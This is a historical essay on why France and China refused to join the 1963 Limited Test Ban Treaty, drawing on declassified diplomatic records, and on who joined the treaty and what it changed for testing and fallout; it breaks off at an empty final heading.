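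McCone, the head of the CIA, wanted to act fast. After a meeting on 21 July, he told Rusk that de Gaulle would probably use his next press conference to take a position he could not abandon without great embarrassment, and that the test ban might then "go out the window". He suggested approaching de Gaulle through Gaston Palewski, the French minister for atomic energy, because ordinary diplomacy was making no progress. McCone noted in a record, which the State Department later published, that Rusk did not respond to the idea.

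The next day Ball sent the president the twelve-page *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy*, which argued against making any nuclear offer. It began with the other side's reasons for making one. De Gaulle would sign only if the United States gave him the knowledge he would otherwise get from tests, and if he kept testing, the Soviet Union would have an excuse to leave the treaty. It also seemed unfair to help the British and refuse the French, to whom Kennedy had already offered the Nassau terms.

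Ball thought a French test posed little risk to the treaty. Harriman's team believed that Khrushchev badly wanted the agreement, and he could hardly claim that a French explosion endangered the Soviet Union's supreme interests, as the withdrawal clause required. American help for France was more likely to cause trouble, because Moscow would complain of bad faith and China would press the Soviet Union for the same help.

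Ball worried most about West Germany. He thought that by signing the treaty the Germans would accept that they would never have nuclear weapons, and would then have to watch French and American scientists work together. He also worried that other allies would conclude that the way to handle the Americans and the British was "to be beastly to them", and that poorer countries would see white nations sharing the bomb with one another.

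He was willing to put up with all this if a French force served American interests, but he was sure it did not. De Gaulle wanted a weapon he could use when the United States chose not to use its own, so he would never really hand it over to NATO, from which he had already withdrawn the French fleet.

If Kennedy went ahead anyway, Ball wanted the first letter to require that France assign its force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had. The draft letter said only that the United States would "explore alternative means" of providing technical information for the French programme. De Gaulle might take that as a promise of help on his own terms and later feel that the Americans and the British had tricked him. Ball preferred an immediate refusal to such a misunderstanding. He thought the best course was to tell de Gaulle about the treaty and offer nothing.

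### Kennedy's letter of 25 July

Charles Bohlen, Kennedy's ambassador in Paris, warned that the "fuzziness" of the president's letter to de Gaulle might cause trouble if the help turned out to be narrow, and proposed more exact wording. Kennedy and his advisers decided on 23 July to keep the vague version. They also removed a sentence about not dismaying the allies because, according to the State Department's record, Kennedy thought that mentioning them would be "a red rag to the General". On 24 July he decided to send the letter at once because de Gaulle's press conference was close.

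*Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle* reached de Gaulle's office on the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. In it, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to delay a final decision until the American, British and French governments had talked. He acknowledged that joining would deprive France of one way of learning about nuclear weapons, but wrote that the United States was willing to "explore alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He admitted that there were political and technical problems and hoped they could be solved.

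This wording was even vaguer than the draft Ball had criticised, since it no longer mentioned technical information or the French programme. Kennedy left out the condition about NATO and did not say what France would receive, which nobody had yet defined. De Gaulle had four days to decide whether the offer was reason to delay his answer.

### De Gaulle's answer

At his press conference on 29 July de Gaulle welcomed the three powers' decision to stop some of their tests, but said that the agreement changed nothing about the terrible threat to the world from the two rivals' nuclear weapons. Only disarmament could change that, he said, and he suggested that the four nuclear powers hold a conference on practical steps, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that deliver the bombs. TIME's *Cold War* doubted that he expected such a conference to succeed. It quoted him as saying that the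 Moscow agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", and that France would go on equipping itself with the same means of destruction as the other powers.

That was the only reply Kennedy had received when he met the press on 1 August. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* took his remarks as a strong hint of nuclear help if France would cooperate in NATO's nuclear defence, the condition his letter had left out. He also said he recognised France as a nuclear power under American law, which affected whether he could share weapon information with it.

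Officials were still considering a further offer in August. Ball (1963) advised against it in *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy*, dated 8 August. He thought that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would damage American interests in Europe and NATO. Ball opposed the whole idea, so his view of what de Gaulle would accept is not neutral, but it is consistent with de Gaulle's refusal in January of Polaris missiles on NATO terms.

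### The French foreign ministry's reasons

The fullest official account of the French position is the *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), now published by CVCE, a Luxembourg centre for documents on European history. The foreign ministry sent this circular to all its diplomatic posts on 7 October because it expected criticism at the United Nations and wanted its diplomats to have answers ready.

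The ministry explained that France was staying out mainly because the treaty was not a real measure of disarmament. It did not destroy, limit or control any category of weapon. The nuclear powers could still improve their warheads by testing underground and add to their stocks, and the Americans admitted to having "tens of thousands" of warheads already. The ministry argued that the treaty's most obvious effect was to preserve the American and Soviet lead. Kennedy had even said that he would keep the test base at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, ready in case the United States needed to test in the atmosphere again.

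France's alternative, dating from 1959, was to start disarmament with the vehicles that carried warheads, since stocks of warheads had grown too large for anyone to be sure of finding them all. States would also convert substantial amounts of their bomb material to peaceful uses, under control at every stage. The position was coherent, but it would have required little of France in 1963, when it had no large stocks to convert.

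The ministry then defended the tests. It said that the Saharan tests would be underground, that the Pacific range would not be ready for several years, and that the programme would be no bigger than the one that had given Britain its weapons. In the ministry's view, the British programme had not provoked the same protests. It promised careful protection against fallout and pointed out that 30,000 French citizens lived in Polynesia. It added that the Australian town of Watson was only about 100 kilometres from Britain's test site at Maralinga. The ministry also wrote that the government saw it as its duty to have the modern weapons that other countries possessed.

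The ministry also rejected the fear that French tests would lead the other powers to resume testing. It argued that the Americans and the Soviets had tested so much that they could stop testing in the air without endangering their security. By the same reasoning, France could not yet stop, because it had exploded only a handful of devices. The ministry also denied that France would be encouraging other countries to build a bomb. It said France could not stop a government that was determined and able to build one, and that few countries had the technology and the money.

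### Exclusion or the need to test

De Gaulle may have refused because the three powers had left France out, or because he needed the tests. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Kennedy had promised close discussion beforehand, but his letter arrived when the text was already finished. Khrushchev had dropped France from the Soviet draft at the Western envoys' request. At the end of July, Bohlen reported in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* that there was a strong tendency in France to believe that Washington would settle its differences with Moscow at Europe's expense.

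Exclusion from the Moscow talks seems a weak explanation for France's refusal to sign. France had left its seat empty at Geneva, where it could have argued over every draft since March 1962. De Gaulle had proposed a conference of the four nuclear powers, however, and he may have seen no point in sitting with seventeen delegations while the other three did the real negotiating. The stronger evidence is that he announced in 1961 that he intended to go on testing, repeated this in 1962, and had a new test range under way a year before the treaty was initialled in Moscow. The circular of October 1963 also contains no complaint about exclusion, although a proud government might not have wanted to give its embassies that argument.

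Two offers could have distinguished between the explanations, but nobody made them. If the three powers had invited France to help draft the treaty and it had still refused to stop testing, exclusion would not have been the reason. De Gaulle's refusal to sign even after receiving American test data without conditions would have shown that the need for data was not enough to explain his decision. Kennedy did offer data, but accepting it would have made France depend on the country from which de Gaulle wanted to be independent, so the response to that offer could not separate the need for data from the desire for independence.

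After 1974 France tested only underground, which the treaty allows, so it could have joined without giving up any planned explosions. It stayed out, which seems to reflect a lasting objection to a treaty that others had written. Yet in 1992 France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose text the Americans and the Soviets had largely worked out between them. That treaty recognises France as a nuclear-weapon state, whereas the 1963 treaty would have made it an ordinary member without a veto over amendments, at a time when other members were trying to use an amendment to ban underground tests too.

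France's need to test therefore explains its refusal in 1963 better than its exclusion from the Moscow talks does. Being left out gave de Gaulle less reason to be polite about refusing, but a French delegate in Moscow would most likely have asked for an exemption or blocked the text. Exclusion probably mattered more later, because it left France without the special rights that might have made membership worthwhile.

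### The Pacific tests

As Ball had predicted, the Soviet Union did not withdraw from the treaty when France tested. But he was wrong that de Gaulle would find it "increasingly difficult" to hold out. France set off its first Pacific explosion at Mururoa atoll in July 1966. In August 1968 it tested its first hydrogen bomb, of about 2.6 megatons, in the air above the neighbouring atoll of Fangataufa. The treaty would have caused France the most trouble with this type of weapon, because a bomb of that size is much harder to contain underground.

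Published counts of France's atmospheric tests differ. Burr and Montford give 50 over the South Pacific. The French government counts 46 there, including five safety trials, which check that a bomb will not go off in an accident. The four Saharan explosions of 1960 and 1961 bring the French total to 50, so Burr and Montford probably counted the Saharan tests as Pacific ones. UNSCEAR leaves out the safety trials and counts 45 for the two regions together.

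### Australia and New Zealand go to court

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice. France was not bound by the 1963 treaty, which it had never joined, so Australia argued that a ban on atmospheric tests had become a rule of general international law, binding on every state. It also claimed that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas.

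France denied that the International Court of Justice had authority over the cases Australia and New Zealand brought against its nuclear tests, and it sent nobody to the hearings. When it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1966, it had excluded disputes about national defence. On 22 June 1973 the judges ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the cases were pending. France tested again that summer and the next.

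In June 1974, however, the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. He and his ministers repeated this in public over the following months. France carried out its last atmospheric test in September.

The Court gave its judgments on 20 December 1974. By nine votes to six, it held that the cases no longer had any object because France had bound itself to stop. A government that publicly makes a promise and means to be bound by it takes on a legal obligation, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a ruling on whether the tests were lawful. The Court never gave that ruling, so it left undecided whether the ban had come to bind states outside the treaty.

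France had refused a treaty that any member can leave on three months' notice, but the Court now held France to a promise that had no withdrawal clause and could not be reconsidered at will. The promise covered only atmospheric tests. When France announced a last series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

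France ended all nuclear testing in January 1996, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September and ratified it in 1998, though that treaty is still not in force. France has never signed or acceded to the 1963 treaty.

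## Why China refused to sign

The Chinese government announced its refusal on 31 July 1963, two days after de Gaulle's press conference. Like de Gaulle, it wanted its own bomb and objected that the treaty limited nobody's weapons. But France had already tested a bomb and China had not, so the ban threatened the Chinese programme at an earlier and more vulnerable stage. Unlike France, China also had a grievance against one of the three drafters, the Soviet Union, which had been its ally since 1950 and had promised in 1957 to help it with nuclear weapons.

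### A plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In its statement of 31 July, the government called it "unthinkable for the Chinese Government to be a party to this dirty fraud", according to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963). It also proposed its own plan, which the premier, Zhou Enlai, sent to all heads of government two days later. In *Letter to All Government Heads*, Zhou (1963) asked every country, nuclear or not, to renounce nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". No country would use, make, test, store, import or export them. Governments would destroy their existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the institutions that researched and built them.

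Four measures would come first:

- Governments would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad.
- They would set up nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asian and Pacific region. The last of these would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- They would stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data for making them.
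- They would end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

Zhou wanted the heads of government of every country to meet and discuss the plan.

On paper, the plan would have ended China's programme along with everyone else's. It was also easy to offer, because the first measure alone would have required the United States to leave its bases in Europe and Asia, which no American government was going to do. Zhou set no timetable and did not mention inspections, over which the test-ban talks had stalled for years.

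American officials called the plan "sweeping and unrealistic", and on 3 August the Soviet government dismissed it as propaganda. *A Reply to Peking* (1963), a Soviet government statement of 21 September, claimed that the Chinese had copied the plan from Soviet disarmament proposals that they had recently called "illusions". It also claimed that by 1 September they had already retreated to a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, like the ban on poison gas.

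The second charge has some support from what the Chinese government did later. In October 1964 it again called for a world conference, but proposed as a first step only that nuclear states promise not to use their weapons. But China was already demanding abolition before the treaty was finished. On 19 July, while Harriman was still negotiating, the party newspaper *People's Daily* published an editorial calling for a ban on making, storing and using nuclear weapons as well as testing them. Marcy quotes it in *China and the Class War 1959-1972*, a commentary sympathetic to Beijing. The government probably believed in the principle of abolition but did not expect anyone to act on it.

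### The Chinese argument and the replies

Zhou told visitors from Kenya on 5 September that the three powers had given up nothing, because they no longer needed to test in the air and had "already gotten the essential data" (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation*, 1963, Wilson Center). Khrushchev had privately told Harriman and Hailsham much the same on 15 July, saying that both sides had tested enough to go on building weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and had asked in April for tests in all environments. But the United States and the Soviet Union had each exploded about 200 devices in the atmosphere and China had exploded none, so Zhou was right that the ban put China at a greater disadvantage.

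He then said that the United States had carried out three underground tests since the signing on 5 August and that its officials were promising more. The Chinese press had strong support for this argument, because the Soviet government had made the same complaint a year earlier. On 29 August 1962 its negotiator in Geneva, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected the Western draft of the limited ban, which later became the basis of the treaty, saying that it "legalized" underground tests and so gave the West a one-sided military advantage.

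The Soviet government gave several answers. On 3 August it said that science was developing so fast that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today", but this did not explain the change. Later that month it argued that the treaty changed nothing, since the United States had already been free to test underground. It added that the Soviet Union could do so too, according to a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. This was correct, but Kuznetsov had known it when he objected. In September the government made a better argument, that the core of Soviet nuclear strength lay in types of weapon that underground tests could not perfect, and that the Soviet Union was ahead in these. On this view, a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for the Americans to catch up in very large bombs.

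Zhou also objected that the treaty still allowed states to use, produce and stockpile nuclear weapons, and he argued that it had "legitimized" all of this. He was right that the treaty left these activities out, and Kennedy's officials were saying the same thing to reassure the Senate. But leaving them out did not make them any more lawful than they had been before the treaty was signed on 5 August. The Soviet government replied that it too would have preferred a ban on all tests, or complete disarmament, and that the treaty was a first success toward those goals.

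Zhou also feared that the Soviet Union, having signed, would stop protesting against American weapons. "It didn't utter a word," he complained. The treaty did not require such silence, and Khrushchev had called for a ban on all tests in a message to a conference in Hiroshima on 3 August, though CIA analysts considered the call perfunctory.

The argument was weakest on help to allies. Zhou told the Kenyans that the United States had promised France the data it would need to do without atmospheric tests, and that all three powers had agreed to this. In fact Kennedy had offered only to explore alternatives, and de Gaulle had not accepted. Zhou also said that the Americans would let every NATO country get nuclear weapons through the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet that several allies would run together. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy's officials instead saw the fleet as a way to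 contain any West German wish for a separate bomb. The Soviet government worried about the fleet as much as the Chinese did.

Zhou claimed that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had limited its own freedom to act. But the treaty banned both governments from helping others test in the air, and neither had promised to withhold weapons or designs. The difference was that the United States was willing to help Britain, while the Soviet Union had stopped helping China four years earlier.

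Zhou concluded that the countries without nuclear weapons had signed away the right to have them and would still face "nuclear blackmail", or threats from states that had the bomb. The treaty does not ban possessing a bomb, and a signatory could develop one through underground tests. But Zhou was roughly right about what the Americans hoped for. On 15 July Harriman told Khrushchev that the Americans believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford write that some of Kennedy's advisers knew this was too optimistic but "believed it was worth a try".

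### Why the Soviet shield was not enough

The Soviet government also answered the charge of monopoly by arguing that China did not need a bomb, because Soviet missiles protected every socialist country and no other socialist government was asking for nuclear weapons. It said that making them would consume resources China did not have, and that a Chinese bomb would lead the United States to arm West Germany and Japan. The September statement quoted Mao, who had supposedly said in September 1958 that China "need not organise the production of such weapons" given Soviet successes and the cost.

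If Mao said this, he said it while he could still expect Soviet help. The two governments had signed an agreement on "new technology for national defence" on 15 October 1957. On 15 August 1963 the Chinese government made public its claim that the Soviet Union had torn up the agreement on 20 June 1959 and refused to supply a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. In its September reply the Soviet government defended not giving allies nuclear weapons, saying that it could not give China the bomb and also protest if the Americans gave one to West Germany.

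By 1963 the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties disagreed about much besides the treaty. Khrushchev believed that states with different social systems could live in peace, and that Communists could prevent a world war. The Chinese leaders accused him of giving up the struggle against the United States, and he accused them of treating war as inevitable. In 1958 he had told Mao that the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and gather its peasants into communes, would not work. The Soviet Union later recalled the specialists it had sent to China, and each side blamed the other for the economic damage. The Chinese also resented Soviet military aid to India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962.

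The quarrel reached a crisis in Moscow in the weeks of the test-ban talks. On 14 June 1963 the Chinese party sent the Soviet party a letter setting out its criticisms, and Chinese diplomats and students handed out copies in the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Bi-Weekly Propaganda Guidance* (1963), a briefing for the agency's own propagandists, records that the Soviet foreign ministry expelled five of them on 27 June. Zhou received the five when they got home.

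A Chinese delegation arrived in Moscow in early July for talks between the Chinese and Soviet parties. Customs officers held its nine members at the airport for an hour and a half, while the other passengers got through in 20 minutes. On 14 July, while the talks continued, *Pravda*, the Soviet party's newspaper, published an open letter from the party leadership replying to the Chinese (CPSU Central Committee, 1963). Harriman and Hailsham met Khrushchev the next day. Deng Xiaoping, who spoke for Mao at the party talks, was attacking Soviet policy while Gromyko negotiated with the two Western envoys in the same city. The party talks ended on 20 July without agreement. Nine days later *People's Daily* printed a photograph of Khrushchev embracing Harriman.

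After the treaty was finished, China and the Soviet Union argued openly over whether China could rely on Soviet protection. At the Hiroshima conference on 5 August, the Soviet delegate, Yuri Zhukov, said that the Soviet Union had "more than once" saved China from attack by Taiwan and had threatened to use atomic weapons on China's behalf. His Chinese counterpart called this an insult to the Chinese people and said that nobody could trust Moscow to honour the alliance of 1950. According to a document in the Wilson Center's archive, one of China's main arguments against the treaty was that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of one socialist state.

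De Gaulle had the same doubt about the United States. But in July 1963 Kennedy was still offering to look for ways to make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. The Soviet government, by contrast, had withdrawn its help from China and by late August was publicly arguing that China should not have a bomb.

### How far the drafters aimed the treaty at China

In August 1963 Peking Radio claimed that the United States and the Soviet Union were working together to keep China from acquiring nuclear weapons. The State Department rejected the charge on 15 August, and a spokesman called it "clearly another propaganda attempt", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

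Declassified records support the Chinese case better than the spokesman did. Burr and Montford write that China's nuclear ambitions were a central consideration in Kennedy's drive for a test ban. He and his advisers thought that a Chinese bomb would threaten American security and weaken American influence in Asia. They considered several ways to prevent it, including military action, and decided that the best was a treaty with the Soviet Union, which would put pressure on China to stop or at least isolate it. They also considered reaching an understanding with Moscow on joint military action if China carried on.

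Some American officials expected Khrushchev to be interested in stopping a Chinese bomb because it would endanger him too. Sherman Kent of the CIA reasoned that if a nuclear-armed China attacked an American ally in East Asia, the United States would strike back, and the Soviet Union would have to choose between watching its ally's defeat and entering a nuclear war it did not want. Other American officials doubted that the Soviet Union still had any influence over China. In October 1962 Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, predicted that China would go ahead with its bomb and that Moscow was unlikely to gain the leverage to dissuade it.

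Kennedy told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev on joint action. Harriman raised the subject on the first afternoon in Moscow by asking about the situation in China. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking himself if he could get a visa. Khrushchev did not respond to later hints either, and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons.

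Khrushchev also wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese leaders, if Harriman read him correctly. In a cable of 18 July, which the U.S. State Department later published, Harriman wrote that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his battle with them for the leadership of international Communism. Since he could not get them to join the ban, he would try to bring in as many countries as possible and leave China "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". The Chinese were competing for the support of poorer countries, whose governments cared about fallout.

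This was a guess by Harriman, the American negotiator, after three days of talks, and he thought it too vague to guide his tactics. But the Soviet government behaved as he expected. At the signing Khrushchev stressed that many states in Asia and Africa were ready to join, and Time reported that he called the rush of signatures "a referendum on all continents". In September his government wrote that this worldwide referendum had dealt the Chinese leaders "a serious moral and political defeat".

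On 21 August the Soviet government had also argued publicly, for the first time, against a Chinese bomb. According to an American analysis in the National Security Archive's collection, its reasons were largely those the United States gave for opposing the spread of nuclear weapons. In its September statement, however, the Soviet government conceded that the decision was China's to make. The Chinese were therefore right that both governments wanted to isolate them and that the Americans wanted to stop their nuclear programme. But the declassified record shows no Soviet agreement to stop it by force, and Khrushchev avoided discussing the idea.

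### The test of 16 October 1964

Chinese diplomats tried to persuade other governments to reject the treaty, with little success. On 12 August 1963 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Pakistan's ambassador that their countries should work together to expose the "fraud", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Pakistan signed two days later. Kenya, whose delegates had heard Zhou's whole argument, joined in 1965.

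The Chinese did no better in the international peace movement, where Communist parties had great influence. In December the French embassy in Moscow read Soviet press reports of a peace council meeting in Warsaw, where a Chinese motion condemning the treaty won 38 votes, 21 of them from the Chinese themselves (Dejean, 1963, *Telegram number 7125/28 from Maurice Dejean*). The Soviet press had an interest in making the result look poor, but by its count only 17 votes came from others, even though North Korea, North Vietnam and Albania took China's side.

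None of this appears to have slowed China's work on the bomb. In late July 1963 Kuo Mo-jo, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would "not be long" before someone broke the nuclear monopoly. But in October Chen Yi told Japanese reporters that a first test was "several years" away because Chinese industry was backward. Soviet officials had mocked China for wanting nuclear weapons when its people did not have enough trousers. "Even if China has to go without trousers, it must have modern weapons," Chen replied, as quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*.

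China exploded its first device less than a year after Chen Yi spoke. If his estimate was honest, the work went faster than he expected, but he may have wanted to hide how close China was. The treaty could not cut off foreign help, because the Soviet Union had already ended its aid in 1959. Nobody can say how fast the Chinese would have worked without the treaty, but the isolation it brought had no visible effect on the timetable.

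On the day of the test, the government issued a statement, a copy of which is published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. It said China was developing nuclear weapons "under compulsion" because of American threats, and would not have needed them if other countries had accepted its proposal to abolish them. It again called the 1963 treaty a fraud. The best-known part, given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, is a pledge that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge may have been partly a response to China's isolation. It gave China something to offer governments that had signed the treaty and feared nuclear war, and China gave up little by making it because its arsenal was far too small for a first strike.

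China continued testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980, six years after France's last atmospheric test. The United States never used the withdrawal clause that Harriman had secured with a Chinese bomb in mind.

### Whether a seat would have changed the decision

Chinese leaders objected to how the three powers made the treaty. China had no seat at the Moscow talks or at Geneva, and its leaders had warned the Soviet government not to "act for China in assuming the obligations to refrain from manufacturing nuclear weapons", according to a document in the Wilson Center's archive. On 3 August 1963 *People's Daily* also accused the Soviet government of bad faith. It claimed that after agreeing to the Moscow talks, the Soviet government had formally told China that the Western position could not serve as a basis for agreement, and that this still seemed to be Soviet policy in early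 June. Khrushchev abandoned that policy in his Berlin speech of 2 July. If the editorial was accurate, China's only ally at the talks had misled it.

A Chinese delegate in Moscow could probably have achieved little except to block the treaty. He might have asked for an exemption for states that had not yet tested, which would have defeated Kennedy's purpose, or presented Zhou's plan, which the Americans would not accept. China had also warned Moscow that it would not tolerate any American-Soviet treaty that aimed to take away its right to make atomic weapons. A seat at the talks would have met the complaint that others were deciding for China, but the government wanted to keep its right to make the weapons.

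The Soviet Union's earlier decision to break its 1957 promise to China might have mattered more. If it had kept the promise, Chinese leaders would have had more reason to trust their ally and perhaps less reason to see the test ban as a conspiracy. But the promise included a sample bomb, so China would probably have tested a bomb sooner.

China's later choices also suggest that having the bomb mattered more to it than helping to draft treaties. It had no hand in writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but it joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state. It did help write the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but by then it had been testing for more than thirty years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that China took part in those negotiations throughout and signed directly after the United States.

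## Who joined and what the treaty changed

Few governments followed France and China in refusing to sign. More than thirty signed the treaty on 8 August 1963, the first day it was open to them. The treaty seems to have had 109 signatories, although the usual count, which Burr and Montford use, is 108. The American and British lists together contain 106 names, and East Germany, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which signed only in Moscow, bring the total to 109. The usual count probably omits one of the governments that others did not recognise.

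### The members

Ratification was slower, and by the end of 1963 the ban bound 25 governments. Kimball and Boese counted 124 parties in 2003, and Montenegro, which left its union with Serbia in 2006, became the 125th. Counting Taiwan would bring the total to 126. Of the 125, 94 signed in 1963 and 31 joined later. Most of the 31 were new states, formed from colonies or from the breakup of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. Some joined with little more than a letter. A 1972 note in *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the American government's list of members, records that Fiji's prime minister declared his country bound "by virtue of the signature of the United Kingdom".

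Sixty-eight members of the United Nations are outside the treaty. Ten of them signed but never ratified it: Algeria, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Haiti, Mali, Paraguay, Portugal and Somalia. None of the ten had a bomb programme in 1963, so they more likely neglected to ratify it than objected to it. South Vietnam also signed, but the government that united the country disowned South Vietnam's treaties. Cuba, North Korea and Saudi Arabia never signed. Kazakhstan has not joined either, although the Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, on what is now Kazakh territory, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

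A test ban matters most for states that could build a nuclear weapon. Atomic Archive counts Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as potential nuclear states among the members. West Germany, Sweden and Japan belong with them, since all three had the industry to build a bomb and Sweden had a bomb research programme. The table gives the earliest date on which each state signed or deposited its papers in any of the three capitals.

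| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Nuclear weapons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 8 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | First explosion in 1974, underground |
| South Africa | Did not sign | 10 October 1963 | Built a few bombs and later dismantled them |
| Sweden | 12 August 1963 | 9 December 1963 | None |
| Israel | 8 August 1963 | 15 January 1964 | Has them by most accounts, but has never announced a test |
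| Japan | 14 August 1963 | 15 June 1964 | None |
| West Germany | 19 August 1963 | 1 December 1964 | None |
| Brazil | 8 August 1963 | 15 December 1964 | None |
| Argentina | 8 August 1963 | 14 November 1986 | None |
| Pakistan | 14 August 1963 | 3 March 1988 | First explosions in 1998, underground |

Seven of the nine had become parties to the treaty by the end of 1964. Argentina and Pakistan signed within a week of its opening but took more than twenty years to ratify it.

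### Joining without a reward

Many governments hurried to sign the treaty, which is a little surprising because it offered no reward for joining. Most of them probably signed because they gave up nothing by doing so and could tell voters who were afraid of fallout that they had done something.

India and Israel had something to lose by joining, but not much. The treaty still allowed them to build a bomb and test it underground, and they could withdraw on three months' notice. India tested a nuclear device underground in 1974 without leaving the treaty.

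Some governments may have joined because they wanted a rival to be bound. Egypt and Israel signed on the same day and ratified within five days of each other in January 1964, although Egypt stated that its ratification did not imply any recognition of Israel. It withdrew the statement in 1980, after the two countries had made peace. Kuwait went further and declared that it had no duty to apply the treaty toward Israel. This had no practical effect, because a state cannot refrain from testing toward some countries and not others. The explanation fits India and Pakistan poorly, since India ratified on the day the treaty entered into force and Pakistan did not ratify until 24 years later.

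Alliances also influenced who joined. Five of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies and East Germany's government signed on the first day, while Albania, which had sided with China, never did. West Germany signed only after weeks of American reassurance. Cuba, however, stayed out even though it depended on Soviet support.

### Tests in the air

By the end of 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded between 435 and 455 devices in the atmosphere, depending on how one counts the American tests. They have exploded none there since the treaty, which is its clearest success, though it did not stop a series in progress. The last Soviet explosions in the air were in December 1962, and the Americans had finished theirs a few weeks earlier. Kennedy had promised in June 1963 not to be the first to resume, and Khrushchev told the envoys that both sides had tested enough.

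A temporary halt might therefore have happened without the treaty. The 1958 moratorium, which had no treaty behind it, held for less than three years, and the two years after it brought the heaviest testing in history. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted to test in every environment, and Soviet generals had pushed Khrushchev to break the last halt. Under the treaty, a government that wanted to resume had to give three months' notice and tell more than a hundred others that its supreme interests were in danger. No party has ever done so, not even the United States after China's first test. The treaty is probably the main reason the halt became permanent.

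The treaty deserves less credit for changes in testing by countries that had not joined. France moved its tests underground after 1974 and China after 1980, though the treaty did not require either to do so. Protests from other governments influenced France at least as much as the treaty did, and by then France had learned to test underground.

### Fallout

The amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere peaked in 1963 and then fell. The decline began because there had been no nuclear explosions in the air since December 1962, before the treaty was signed. Debris from the 1961 and 1962 explosions was already in the stratosphere and would have come down with or without the treaty. The treaty kept new debris from replacing it.

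Radioactive carbon in the air also declined, but more slowly. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, and by the mid-1960s the tests had roughly doubled the amount in the northern atmosphere. The level then dropped year after year because the big explosions had stopped and the sea and living things were absorbing the carbon. Decay had almost nothing to do with the drop, since carbon-14 takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

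People living downwind of the Nevada test site benefited first. Most of the danger there came from iodine-131, which decays quickly, so most of the risk ended within weeks of the last atmospheric test, except when underground tests leaked.

How much illness the treaty prevented depends on what the governments would otherwise have done. One more series of tests on the scale of those in 1961 and 1962 would have added greatly to the world's radiation dose. French and Chinese tests together added far less.

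### The Senate and the Joint Chiefs' price

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the senators voting. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. Edward Teller, the physicist who had directed one of the two main weapons laboratories, was already attacking it along with Republicans on the right. The Chiefs endorsed the treaty, grudgingly, in return for four promises, which officials called the safeguards:

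- The United States would run a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests.
- It would keep its weapons laboratories modern and well funded.
- It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere at short notice.
- It would improve its national means of detection, so that it could catch violations and follow the Soviet and Chinese programmes.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the 66 required, so Kennedy may have conceded more than he needed to. He could not know the result in August, and he wanted a large margin. Without the safeguards, the Chiefs might also have openly opposed the treaty, and the vote would then have been quite different.

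The first promise had the largest consequences. By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States set off more than 700 underground explosions between 1963 and its last test in 1992. The Soviet Union, which had tested underground only twice before 1963, then did so nearly 500 times. Worldwide, about 1,380 underground tests took place from 1964 to 1996, or roughly 42 a year, compared with an average of about 30 tests of every kind a year before 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit the size of underground tests until 1974, when a separate treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons. That treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

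The treaty does not account for all of this. American testing was already moving underground. Of the 178 tests that Kimball and Boese count for 1962, about 60 were underground. Without the treaty, the United States would have kept testing both underground and in the air. The Soviet programme changed more, because the treaty banned tests in the environments where it had carried out nearly all of its own.

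### Whether the limited ban delayed a full one

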